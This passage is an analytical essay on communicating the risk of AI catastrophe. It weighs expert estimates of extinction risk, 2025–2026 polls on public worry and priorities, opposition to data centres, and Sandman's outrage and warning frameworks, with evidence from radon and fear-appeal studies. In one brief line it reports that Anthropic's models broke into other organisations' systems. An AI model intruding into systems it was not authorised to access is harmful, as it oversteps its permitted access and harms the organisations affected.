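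Two of the three had argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people should think of AI as they do electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. If they are right, a sudden loss of control is less likely than Ord supposed. Their argument gives less reason to lower an estimate of the risk of misuse, because attackers don't need the committee approval that may delay a hospital's adoption of a new system for years. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience to the harm the most neglected defence.

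Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to the language of the debate. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", Sinha complained that safety concerns had taken over public discussion and that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern. This criticism of the language may be right, but it doesn't establish how likely AI is to kill everyone.

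Philosophers have also criticised large figures for existential risk, although some of their best-known objections concern calculations of the benefit of reducing the risk, not its probability. Nick Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this seemingly tiny reduction is enormous, because humanity would need to get its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years. Many people who worry about existential risk put the risk per century at 15 to 20 per cent.

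Thorstad's second objection is that preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. In one model, a $250 billion programme against biological threats costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each future year of life it saves. When he adds a 20 per cent chance of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. So if a campaigner says that extinction is very likely, that weakens the claim that preventing one cause of it would save trillions of future people. Neither objection changes the chance that people alive today will die in an AI catastrophe, which is the hazard most warnings are about.

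### What a hundredfold disagreement does

Suppose one person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next ten years, and another thinks the chance is 0.01 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are:

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

The higher figure isn't extreme in this debate. Ord's 10 per cent per century, spread evenly, would be about 1.05 per cent per decade, though not all of that risk is of extinction. The lower figure is also within the range that serious sceptics might give. AI Impacts discusses the objection that people who answer "5 per cent" may mean something closer to 0.01 per cent.

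Comparing AI with car accidents shows how much depends on which estimate of the risk we use. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, which must therefore be around 0.1 per cent. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. If the chance of extinction from AI in that decade is 1 per cent, AI is ten times as dangerous to an American as cars are, but if it is 0.01 per cent, AI is a tenth as dangerous.

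Suppose an audience is about as worried about AI as about driving. Going by expected deaths alone, someone who puts the figure higher for AI than for driving would say that the audience needs a warning, and someone who puts it lower would say that the audience needs calming down. The two could agree about every survey of public feeling and still choose opposite kinds of risk communication.

People who are unsure which estimate to believe can combine them. If they give the 1 per cent estimate one chance in ten of being right and the 0.01 per cent estimate nine in ten, the combined probability is:

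0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.109%

The weighted average is 8.7 million expected deaths, almost eleven times the lower estimate. Someone who mostly agrees with the sceptics would therefore treat AI as about as dangerous as cars. A weakness of this method is that anybody can raise the average by proposing a more frightening number, so a high estimate needs some reason behind it before it gets even a tenth of the weight.

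Expected deaths also don't reflect whether people would die separately or all at once. The figure of eighty million is a weighted average of two outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which nobody does. As with the town near Sandman's nuclear plant, people may reasonably mind a chance of losing everyone at once more than the same expected number of separate deaths.

Even if people were given an exact probability, their worry wouldn't be proportional to it. Readers in the Middletown experiment didn't reliably respond to a tenfold difference in a tiny risk. A communicator can hope to move people from unconcerned to concerned, but probably can't make them a hundred times more worried about a 1 per cent risk than about a 0.01 per cent risk.

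Some decisions don't require settling the probability. Shulman and Thornley point out that knowing a risk exceeds some low value is often enough. Requiring outside tests of powerful models might be justified at either probability, but a long halt to all training might be justified only at the higher one. People who ask for a specific measure in a warning can therefore state how large the risk must be to justify it.

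### Stating an uncertain hazard

Campaigners who give their own estimate of the danger can explain how they reached it, so listeners can see which step they doubt. But listeners have little reason to trust a stranger's estimate, especially since people who think the danger is tiny rarely become campaigners.

The median of an expert survey doesn't depend on the speaker's judgement, and anyone can look it up, but people can easily mistake it for a measurement. A speaker can accurately say that half the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more, which also implies that the other half put it no higher than 5 per cent. It would be false to say that "scientists have found a 5 per cent chance of extinction".

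A range shows the disagreement, but a wide one lets people pick whichever end suits them. People may hear "between 0.01 and 10 per cent" as "nobody knows, so don't worry". It helps to say who holds each view and why, and to use the same outcome and period for both ends. A range is meaningless if one end is Ord's estimate for a century and the other is METR's judgement about the models of one month.

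Describing the worst case gets attention and tells emergency planners what they might have to deal with, but it leaves out the probability. People tend to focus on the worst case when somebody else imposes a risk, so many will hear a possibility as a forecast. If the forecast has a date, such as the end of the decade, the warner also loses credibility when the date passes without a disaster. Relying on people to mistake a possibility for a forecast also raises an ethical question about honesty.

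Sandman advises proclaiming uncertainty, which means announcing it at the start instead of admitting it under questioning. Someone warning about loss of control might say, "Nobody can measure this risk. Many AI researchers think there is at least a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe, and others think that is far too high. Independent reviewers thought the immediate danger from one leading company's models was low last summer, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But the reviewers weren't sure the company's tests would have shown a greater danger."

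A statement like that can hold up whichever way new evidence points, but it may not reassure people or rouse them. Companies build AI, so uncertainty about it may well alarm people, but someone who thinks of AI as a handy app on her phone could take the doubt as a reason to do nothing, as homeowners did with radon. The speaker should also say clearly what is known. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but Anthropic's models did break into other organisations' systems.

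## Measuring how upset people are about AI

How upset people are about AI has to be measured separately from the hazard, and the result depends on whether a poll measures concern or priorities. In September 2026, 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About four months earlier, only 6 per cent of registered voters put AI among their two most important issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Both results can be right, because people can worry about AI and still care more about the price of food.

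### Worry, priority, anger and action

Headlines about AI polls often lump four things together. People can say they are worried about AI. They can rank it highly among the problems they care about, which pollsters call salience. They can be angry at somebody, such as a company or a president. And they can act, by voting on the issue, going to a planning meeting or, at the extreme, making threats or carrying out attacks.

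In Sandman's model, outrage covers worry and anger. Salience and action aren't part of it, but they help to show how strong it is, because telling a pollster that you are worried takes little effort. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from New Mexico who has "all the normal concerns" about AI, including that it will make people lazy, but says the speed of its development "doesn't really bother me". Many pollsters would count her as concerned, but she is hardly outraged.

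Salience and action are imperfect signs of outrage too. AI can fall in the rankings because a war has started, even if people are as worried about AI as before. And people can act only if there is something they can do. A resident can object to a new building at a council meeting, but it is much less obvious what she can do about human extinction.

Some poll questions that are treated as measures of worry measure something else. Asking how likely AI is to destroy humanity measures how great people think the hazard is, and someone can give a high figure calmly. Asking whether companies should slow down measures opinion about policy.

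### Opinion before 2026

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Many were worried about AI, but they ranked it low among the problems facing them. The foundation still announced that the public was "ready to mobilize", and the press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes five groups as closest to civic action. But that November, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation.

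The same month, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy was named by 44 per cent and technology by 0 per cent.

General worry had stopped rising well before then. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 38 per cent were more concerned. That share rose to 52 per cent by summer 2023 and has stayed close to that since, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. But Pew's question can't show whether feelings have become stronger, since someone who has gone from uneasy to furious gives the same answer both times.

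The share of respondents who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise, from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in the same 2026 survey.

Comparing different pollsters can produce a trend that isn't there. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of them expected AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expected it to be good. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults in October, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society. The 17-point difference isn't reliable evidence of a rise over those eight months, because nearly everybody in the October poll took a side, with another 42 per cent calling AI good for society, while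 44 per cent of Pew's respondents had chosen neither good nor bad.

When pollsters repeated their own questions during 2026, the answers moved less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of adults thought there was too little regulation of AI in February and March, and 68 per cent thought so in June and July.

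### How many people fear extinction

The share of people who seem to fear human extinction depends heavily on the question. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI, and several pollsters asked about the end of humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers one of these polls, which Public First conducted for Politico.

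| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely: 27% |
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain: 17%; significant: 20%; moderate: 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationally, published 30 September | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | Very: 38%; somewhat: 35% |
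| ABC News | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | How great the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | High: 33% |

Only Quinnipiac asked about a feeling, and its question includes even mild concern, which a person can have about something she thinks very unlikely. The other three ask about hazard. About a third of Americans seem to think the risk is substantial. The 17 per cent who call the destruction of humanity almost certain are far more pessimistic than most AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 per cent in 2023.

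Most of these people don't treat the issue as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25 per cent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2 per cent, who ranked AI in their top two, were about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Another 4 per cent of voters ranked AI that highly without expecting extinction, which is about 5 per cent of the voters who didn't expect it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly any more likely than the rest to call AI a top issue, and rounding could account for the whole difference.

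Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain and Yank-Jacobs call the two most exposed to AI.

### How high AI ranks

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that also tests political messages, measures the importance of issues with a method called maxdiff. Respondents see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, and the firm combines their choices into one ranking. AI came 29th of 39 issues in a presentation from early 2026 (Blue Rose Research, 2026) and 30th of 40 in the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), from March. The firm also found that AI was rising in importance faster than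 any other issue it tracked, but AI was still in the bottom third of both rankings.

A ranking like this is a harder test than asking whether something matters, because people have to put one priority above another. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, who could call every priority important without choosing between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and majorities said it of the environment and the economy.

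Other polls make concern about AI hard to detect. Reuters/Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults in August for "the most important problem facing the U.S. today" and listed 14 problems, none of which was AI. Only 7 per cent chose "other". A worker who expected to lose her job to AI could have chosen "economy, unemployment, and jobs", which came first with 22 per cent.

AI ranks much higher when people are asked about the years ahead. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. People could name several concerns, and they were asked about a period when they expect AI to matter more. All these rankings date from August or earlier, so they can't show whether September's warnings made AI a higher priority.

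### Who people blame

The polls contain more evidence of distrust than of anger. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. In May, 78 per cent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies were trying to replace human workers. But 71 per cent also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. Distrust is one of Sandman's twelve components of outrage, but a person can distrust a company without getting angry at it.

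Distrust can also make people dismiss a warning. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere when they said the technology could kill everyone, while 26 per cent thought the claim was marketing.

Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. This is weak evidence of how people feel about AI in particular, because 65 per cent disapproved of his overall performance as president in the August Reuters/Ipsos poll. Neither party gains much from his unpopularity on AI, since 39 per cent of adults told Labow's colleagues at AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue.

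*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes some of the best evidence that people object to more than the hazard, Blue Rose's November poll of just over 2,000 adults. Blue Rose asked about futures that AI companies present as success. It found that 65 per cent rejected a world without work, 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Making AI safer wouldn't answer those objections, because they are to futures in which everything has gone to plan.

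Blue Rose also found that 58 per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Support for stopping is weaker when people have milder options. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue it. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it.

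*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, had already criticised Blue Rose for leading an earlier report with opinions about a hypothetical superintelligence. It also objected that the firm had shown people a political advertisement with an unfounded claim that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. The criticism of hypothetical questions also applies to the button, because pushing it in a survey has no consequences, whereas a real halt would affect people's work, savings and favourite apps.

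### Data centres and the midterms

Beyond answering surveys, people have acted mainly against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones anywhere in the country, ABC News reports, and even more oppose having one in their own community. Alexander (2026), in *American opposition to AI grows*, cites two polls from the summer in which 75 and 70 per cent opposed one nearby. He also says his state representative told him that more and more residents were "hopping mad". A Democratic pollster quoted by the *New York Times* called the movement "bottom up".

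Some candidates in the November midterm elections campaigned against data centers. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, ran an advertisement calling his opponent, Stacy Garrity, the "number one fan of data centers", and Garrity ran one attacking him over "data centers in our backyards". Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year halt to building them. The advertisements show what campaigns thought would win votes. After the election, the publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

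Most of this anger has little to do with a loss of control over AI. When Fox News asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, they cited energy and water most often and dislike of AI far less often. A campaigner would therefore be wrong to count everyone at a data centre protest as worried about extinction.

### Rating three AI risks on the twelve components

Sandman's components can help explain why the same technology upsets people in different ways. The table shows how three AI risks might rate for an American parent who lives near a planned data centre and whose child uses a chatbot. "High" means more upsetting. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

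| Component | Loss of control | Data centre nearby | Chatbot used by one's child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or coerced | High: nobody asked the public before building advanced AI | High: neighbours can't opt out of living near it | Medium: parents can refuse, but the child may use one at a friend's house |
| Natural or industrial | High: companies create the danger | High: it is an industrial building | High: it is a commercial product |
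| Familiar or exotic | High: nobody has lived through anything like it | Medium: it looks like a warehouse but is new to the area | Low: the parent may use the same chatbot at work |
| Memorable | Medium: films supply images of it, but there are no victims to remember | High: neighbours see and hear it every day | High: news stories describe individual children |
| Dreaded | High: the worst outcome is the end of humanity | Low: noise and bills annoy more than they terrify | High: parents dread self-harm |
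| Chronic or catastrophic | High: everyone could die at once | Low: the effects build up over years | Low: harm comes to one child at a time |
| Knowable | High: expert estimates differ at least a hundredfold | Low: residents can measure noise and read their bills | Medium: parents can ask about conversations but won't see them all |
| Controlled by me or by others | High: one person can't stop a laboratory | Medium: residents can go to hearings and vote | Medium: parents can set rules but can't always enforce them |
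| Fair or unfair | Medium: developers share the danger but keep the profits | High: neighbours bear the costs while most users live elsewhere | Medium: the company profits, but the child gets help with homework |
| Morally relevant | High: risking other people's lives without asking seems wrong | Medium: some people see the water use as wasteful | High: harming children is taboo |
| Trustworthy sources | High: most Americans distrust AI companies' leaders | High: residents depend on the developer's own forecasts | Medium: parents may distrust the company but like the product |
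| Responsive process | Medium: companies publish warnings but keep building | Medium: some developers listen and others don't | Medium: parental controls help if they work |

Loss of control is rated "high" on nine components, the data centre on five and the child's chatbot on four. The number of high ratings doesn't seem to predict outrage, since data centres are what people hold meetings about and get candidates to change their positions on. Loss of control would still come first if we counted only trust, control and responsiveness, to which Sandman gives particular weight.

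One explanation is that the components describe how upsetting a risk is once people are paying attention to it. People notice a data centre next door, but loss of control isn't tied to a place, and its near misses have happened inside computer systems that most people will never see.

Lack of control can also increase worry while discouraging action. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up the murderous robots in the film *Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". According to Sandman's list of outrage factors, that helplessness should make him more upset. It may also be why he isn't at a meeting about AI, whereas opponents of a data centre can lobby a planning board.

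The profiles are better at predicting what people object to. The data centre scores high on coercion and unfairness and low on dread, and its opponents complain mainly about energy and water. Loss of control has high ratings for trust and control, which fits the large majorities who want AI kept under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent would also make companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

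Voluntariness may also help explain why 57 per cent of people in the October ABC News poll called AI bad for society, but only 49 per cent called it bad for them personally. People mostly choose how they use AI themselves, but they don't choose how everybody else uses it. In June, 79 per cent of voters felt that they controlled technology rather than the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). That result is about technology in general, and people probably have their phones in mind more than future AI models.

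The profile predicts that parents who know children's chatbots and feel in charge of them will be fairly calm, while parents who have read about a child's suicide will be very upset. The national results don't separate parents whose children use chatbots from other adults, so they can't test this. One person can also feel both ways. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Ortutay and Sanders's story, regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about what it does to children.

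### Where outrage is high and where it is low

AI as a whole is no longer a low-outrage risk, but the answer is different for each danger.

Outrage about data centres is high, and people act on it. Where measurements show little harm, this calls for outrage management, such as giving residents a say over noise limits. If a data centre is making people ill or raising their bills, the problem needs to be fixed as well.

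Worry about jobs is widespread and probably fairly strong. In October, 65 per cent of adults saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and most people blame companies for wanting to replace workers. Because the size of the hazard is uncertain, job loss suits the open discussion that Sandman recommends when hazard and outrage are both moderate. Someone who has just lost a job to AI is in a personal crisis and needs practical help.

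Many people see AI misuse as a serious hazard but seem to show little outrage about it. ABC News reports that 73 per cent of adults see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger it asked about. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Few of them seem to be campaigning about misuse. This calls for precaution advocacy, though people who warn about misuse can spend less time arguing that the danger exists and more on what to do.

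Concern about extinction is widespread, but the rankings up to August don't show that it has become salient. If the hazard is high, most people need precaution advocacy, and the minority who are already very frightened need crisis communication. If the hazard is tiny, that minority needs outrage management instead, and there is little reason to alarm anyone else.

The right approach to people who think extinction is likely but rank it low depends on whether they are apathetic or in denial. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several barriers, including that people avoid thinking about death and that extinction has no obvious connection to their own lives. Avoiding thoughts of death is close to denial, whereas someone who sees no connection may need one explained. The polls don't distinguish between these groups, so a communicator has to ask people directly.

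Young adults are among the most upset about AI and also use it the most. In October, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. In Pew's February survey, 66 per cent of people under 30 used chatbots, more than in any other age group. Warning them as if they knew nothing about AI, or as if they must like it because they use it, will probably annoy them.

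Liberals and conservatives have moved further apart in their concern about AI. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure was 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. In the October ABC News poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If the danger is great, precaution advocates have more concern to raise about extinction among conservatives, though many already see a risk. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44 per cent backed a pause.

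## Writing a warning for people who are not concerned

About a quarter of American voters told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not name it as one of their top two issues. Sandman would find out why these voters aren't doing anything before writing them a warning, because a frightening message that gets one person to act can make another refuse to think about the subject.

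### Why people do nothing

Sandman (2004), in *When People Are "Under-Reacting" to Risk*, gives safety managers a list of questions to ask in order. He first asks whether people really are underreacting, since they may be more worried than they let on, or the manager may be exaggerating the danger. Then he asks whether somebody could remove the danger instead. If an affordable repair exists, he thinks persuading people to protect themselves is a poor and even unethical substitute. An AI company that finds a gap in its safeguards should close the gap before it tells customers to be careful.

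Sandman asks what people know and feel only after that. He says his clients blame ignorance far too often. The table shows how the other main explanations apply to AI.

| Reason for doing nothing | What the person might say | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | "I suppose it's a problem, but I've got enough going on." | Raise concern briefly and offer a first step |
| Denial | "Can we talk about something else?" | Treat the fear as reasonable, and offer support and something useful to do |
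| Disbelief | "It can't even get my opening hours right." | Start from the reason for the doubt, then give evidence |
| Helplessness | "What am I supposed to do about it?" | Suggest something the person can do, and explain how it could work |
| Dislike of the remedy | "You want to ban the thing I use for invoices." | Change the proposal, or explain what it leaves alone |

The reason people give for being unconcerned may not be the real one. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI, may feel as helpless as he sounds. But Sandman (2009), in *Climate Change Risk Communication*, points out that people also say "there's nothing I can do" as a polite way to tell a campaigner that she is boring them. Disbelief needs care too, because the doubter may be right. Someone who has read Kapoor and colleagues and thinks a sudden loss of control is unlikely deserves an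 argument rather than a louder warning.

Denial matters most to the choice of message. Alarming news gives an apathetic person a reason to start thinking about the danger, but it makes someone in denial try harder not to think about it, because she already finds it unbearable.

In *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that this had happened in the campaign against nuclear weapons. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, gave speeches describing what one small warhead would do if it exploded where her listeners were sitting. Activists called these speeches "bombing runs". Thousands of people joined the movement after hearing one, but Sandman and Valenti believed others left more numb than they had arrived. One evening somebody interrupted and said, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

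Sandman's test for denial is to say something alarming and watch how people react. He imagines people who come across *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, by accident on a plane. Those who finish it more eager to act were apathetic beforehand, while those who say that Gore is a propagandist, or that it's too late anyway, were probably in denial. But people who disagree with Gore would say the same things. The test also upsets people who can't bear any more alarm. Sandman couldn't find much quantitative evidence for or against the importance of denial about climate change.

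Sandman is fairly sure that denial is less common than apathy, and that a warning hardly ever pushes someone straight from apathy into denial. But in 1986 he and Valenti thought most Americans were numb about nuclear war rather than apathetic, so which response is more common evidently depends on the issue. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

It is gentler to ask people when they last thought about the danger and what they did next. A man who lost sleep after reading about AI and has avoided the news ever since isn't apathetic. A campaigner addressing a crowd can't ask, so they should say plenty about useful actions people can take, which Sandman thinks help with both apathy and denial.

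### Planning before writing

Sandman has taught the same planning sequence since the 1970s: goals, audiences, appeals, media and messengers, and finally messages. In *Strategic Safety Communication* (2015), he tells readers that if the page is still blank when they sit down to draft a presentation, they have missed the point, because they should already have filled it with the earlier steps.

A goal is something the campaigner wants to happen. Sandman once asked a client who wanted to raise awareness of climate change what would happen if awareness rose but nobody cared or did anything. "Raise awareness of AI risk" has the same fault, especially since most Americans already say they are concerned. "Get 200 people to email their state senator before the committee votes" is a goal, because the campaigner will know whether it happened.

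The goal determines the audience. AI campaigners will find it easiest to talk to people who already follow AI news, but if the goal is to persuade a senator, those people may not live in the senator's district. Sometimes the best audience is someone who can influence the people the campaign needs to persuade. Early seat belt and recycling campaigns recruited children, who then nagged their parents.

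Sandman considers choosing appeals the core of the plan. An appeal is something the audience already wants or values that the campaigner can connect to the goal. When factories introduced hard hats, many workers who ignored talk of safety liked the idea that a hard hat showed they were brave enough to work somewhere dangerous. A parent who doubts that her own child needs a vaccine may care about being fair to a neighbour's child who can't have one. Opponents of vaccination use the same approach when they talk about parental freedom. For AI, the appeal might be a dislike of companies assessing their own work, or a parent's wish to decide what her child uses.

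Barriers are whatever already inclines people against the goal. With apathetic people, Sandman usually puts more effort into the appeals than the barriers, because lack of interest is the main obstacle. Other objections come up once people get interested, so the campaigner should know them in advance.

The medium and the messenger have to suit both the audience and the appeal. An AI researcher can explain how a model behaved in a test, but shop owners may find another shop owner more believable on whether a new rule would ruin them. The campaigner drafts the message only after choosing the medium and messenger, then tests it on people like the audience. Sandman recommends testing because someone who finds a subject fascinating is a bad judge of what will interest people who don't.

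### Seven stages and a radon test

Deciding to do something and doing it are separate steps, and people can get stuck at either. Neil Weinstein, with some help from Sandman, developed a seven-stage model of this process. The examples here apply the model to a proposal for outside safety tests of powerful AI. Most of the advice comes from *Watch Out!* (Sandman, 2007), a column with twenty rules for warning apathetic people.

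1. Unaware: she has never heard of the proposal. News coverage is good at changing that.
2. Aware but not engaged: she has heard of it and moved on. She needs to hear how serious the danger is.
3. Deciding: she is weighing it up, and wants to know how it affects her and what she could do.
4. Decided not to act: she has considered it and said no. She needs an entirely different set of messages.
5. Decided to act: she means to email her senator but hasn't. Reminders and an easy first step help.
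6. Acting: she sends the email.
7. Keeping it up: she goes on to do more, which is likelier if somebody thanks her and tells her what happened.

The best evidence that different stages need different messages comes from research on radon. Sandman and Weinstein expected news about radon to meet with apathy, though officials had feared panic. Weinstein, Sandman and Roberts (1991), in *Perceived Susceptibility and Self-Protective Behavior*, telephoned some of the 647 people in a field experiment to tell them they lived in a high-risk area. Those people ordered no more test kits than people who got general advice.

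Weinstein, Lyon, Sandman and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, then tried separating the two steps. They worked in Columbus, Ohio, where roughly two-thirds or more of homes had radon above the level at which the EPA recommends action. All 1,897 homeowners in the final sample watched a six-minute film of basic facts, after which 29 per cent were undecided about testing and 71 per cent said they had decided to test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got a five-minute film about the high risk in Columbus. Another got a five-minute film on how to test, with a form for ordering a kit for as little as $7. A third got both films, and the fourth got neither. Nine or ten weeks later, interviewers asked the homeowners whether they had ordered a test.

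| Stage after the first film | No second film | Risk film | How-to film and form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Decided to test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

Among undecided people, 42 per cent of those who saw only the risk film got at least as far as deciding to test, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw no second film. But the risk film didn't lead them to order more tests. For people who had already decided, hearing more about the danger made no reliable difference, while the how-to film and form roughly quadrupled orders. A campaigner who keeps sending frightening articles to people who already mean to write to their senator is probably making the mistake of repeating the danger instead of helping them act.

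The figures also fit the idea that people take one step at a time. With both films, 54.5 per cent of undecided people made at least the first move, and 35.8 per cent of those who had already decided went on to order. If the two steps are independent, the share of undecided people who end up ordering should be:

0.545 × 0.358 = 19.5%

The actual share was 18.7 per cent. Weinstein and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove distinct stages exist, since a complex enough equation without stages might fit just as well.

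The participants were also unusually willing. They had agreed to watch films about radon, 77 per cent were college graduates, and the researchers left out anyone who had decided against testing. In the first phone calls, people who were undecided or had never thought about testing outnumbered those who had decided to test by about five to one. The basic film may have changed many minds, but the trial can't show how many because everyone watched it. Even these viewers resisted the bad news. After hearing that 73 per cent of local homes had high radon, they estimated the chance that their own home did at 54 per cent on average.

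A rewritten letter can work on a wider audience. For *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*, Timmons and Lunn (2023) sent letters to 3,500 Irish households in high-radon areas. Of the households that received the environment agency's usual letter, 22 per cent tested for radon, compared with 33 per cent of those that received a simpler version that gave the risk as a frequency and appealed to reciprocity. A redesigned envelope didn't help, and adding a map of local risk reduced testing to 26 per cent. Because the new letter differed in several ways, Timmons and Lunn can't tell which change mattered, or whether one of them reduced testing.

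AI campaigners can use the method from these trials, but they can't assume they will get the same percentages. A radon kit is cheap and lets a homeowner test her own house, whereas an email to a senator protects nobody unless enough other people send one too.

### How frightening to be

Sandman thinks warning people without frightening them is possible but much harder, and that the fear should be in proportion to the risk. He called the evidence for this "unequivocal", which is too strong, because researchers have argued for decades about fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they ignore the advice. Some of the critics reviewed in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* think such messages provoke defensiveness and work only in very rare cases.

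On average, the experiments support Sandman. PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) covers a meta-analysis by Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues, which pooled results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a random person who got the more frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear made things worse.

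This seems to contradict the claim that alarm backfires on people in denial, but the experiments may have included few such people. When Sandman and Valenti reviewed the earlier research, they found virtually no studies of audiences who were already very frightened, partly because terrifying people on purpose is unethical. They also cite a correlation of only 0.36 between how much fear a message contained and how much the audience felt. Most of the research is about making calm people somewhat more afraid. It supports frightening apathetic people moderately, but doesn't show how a warning affects people who are already very frightened.

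Giving people an effective action is also important because it affects how they respond to fear. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear changed behaviour most when people also heard that they could do something that works. Strong fear with little such reassurance produced the most defensive responses. Messages can offer little reassurance either by leaving out what people can do or by casting doubt on it, and *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separates the two. An AI warning that doesn't mention a remedy is incomplete, but one that says nobody can stop AI now gives people a reason not to act.

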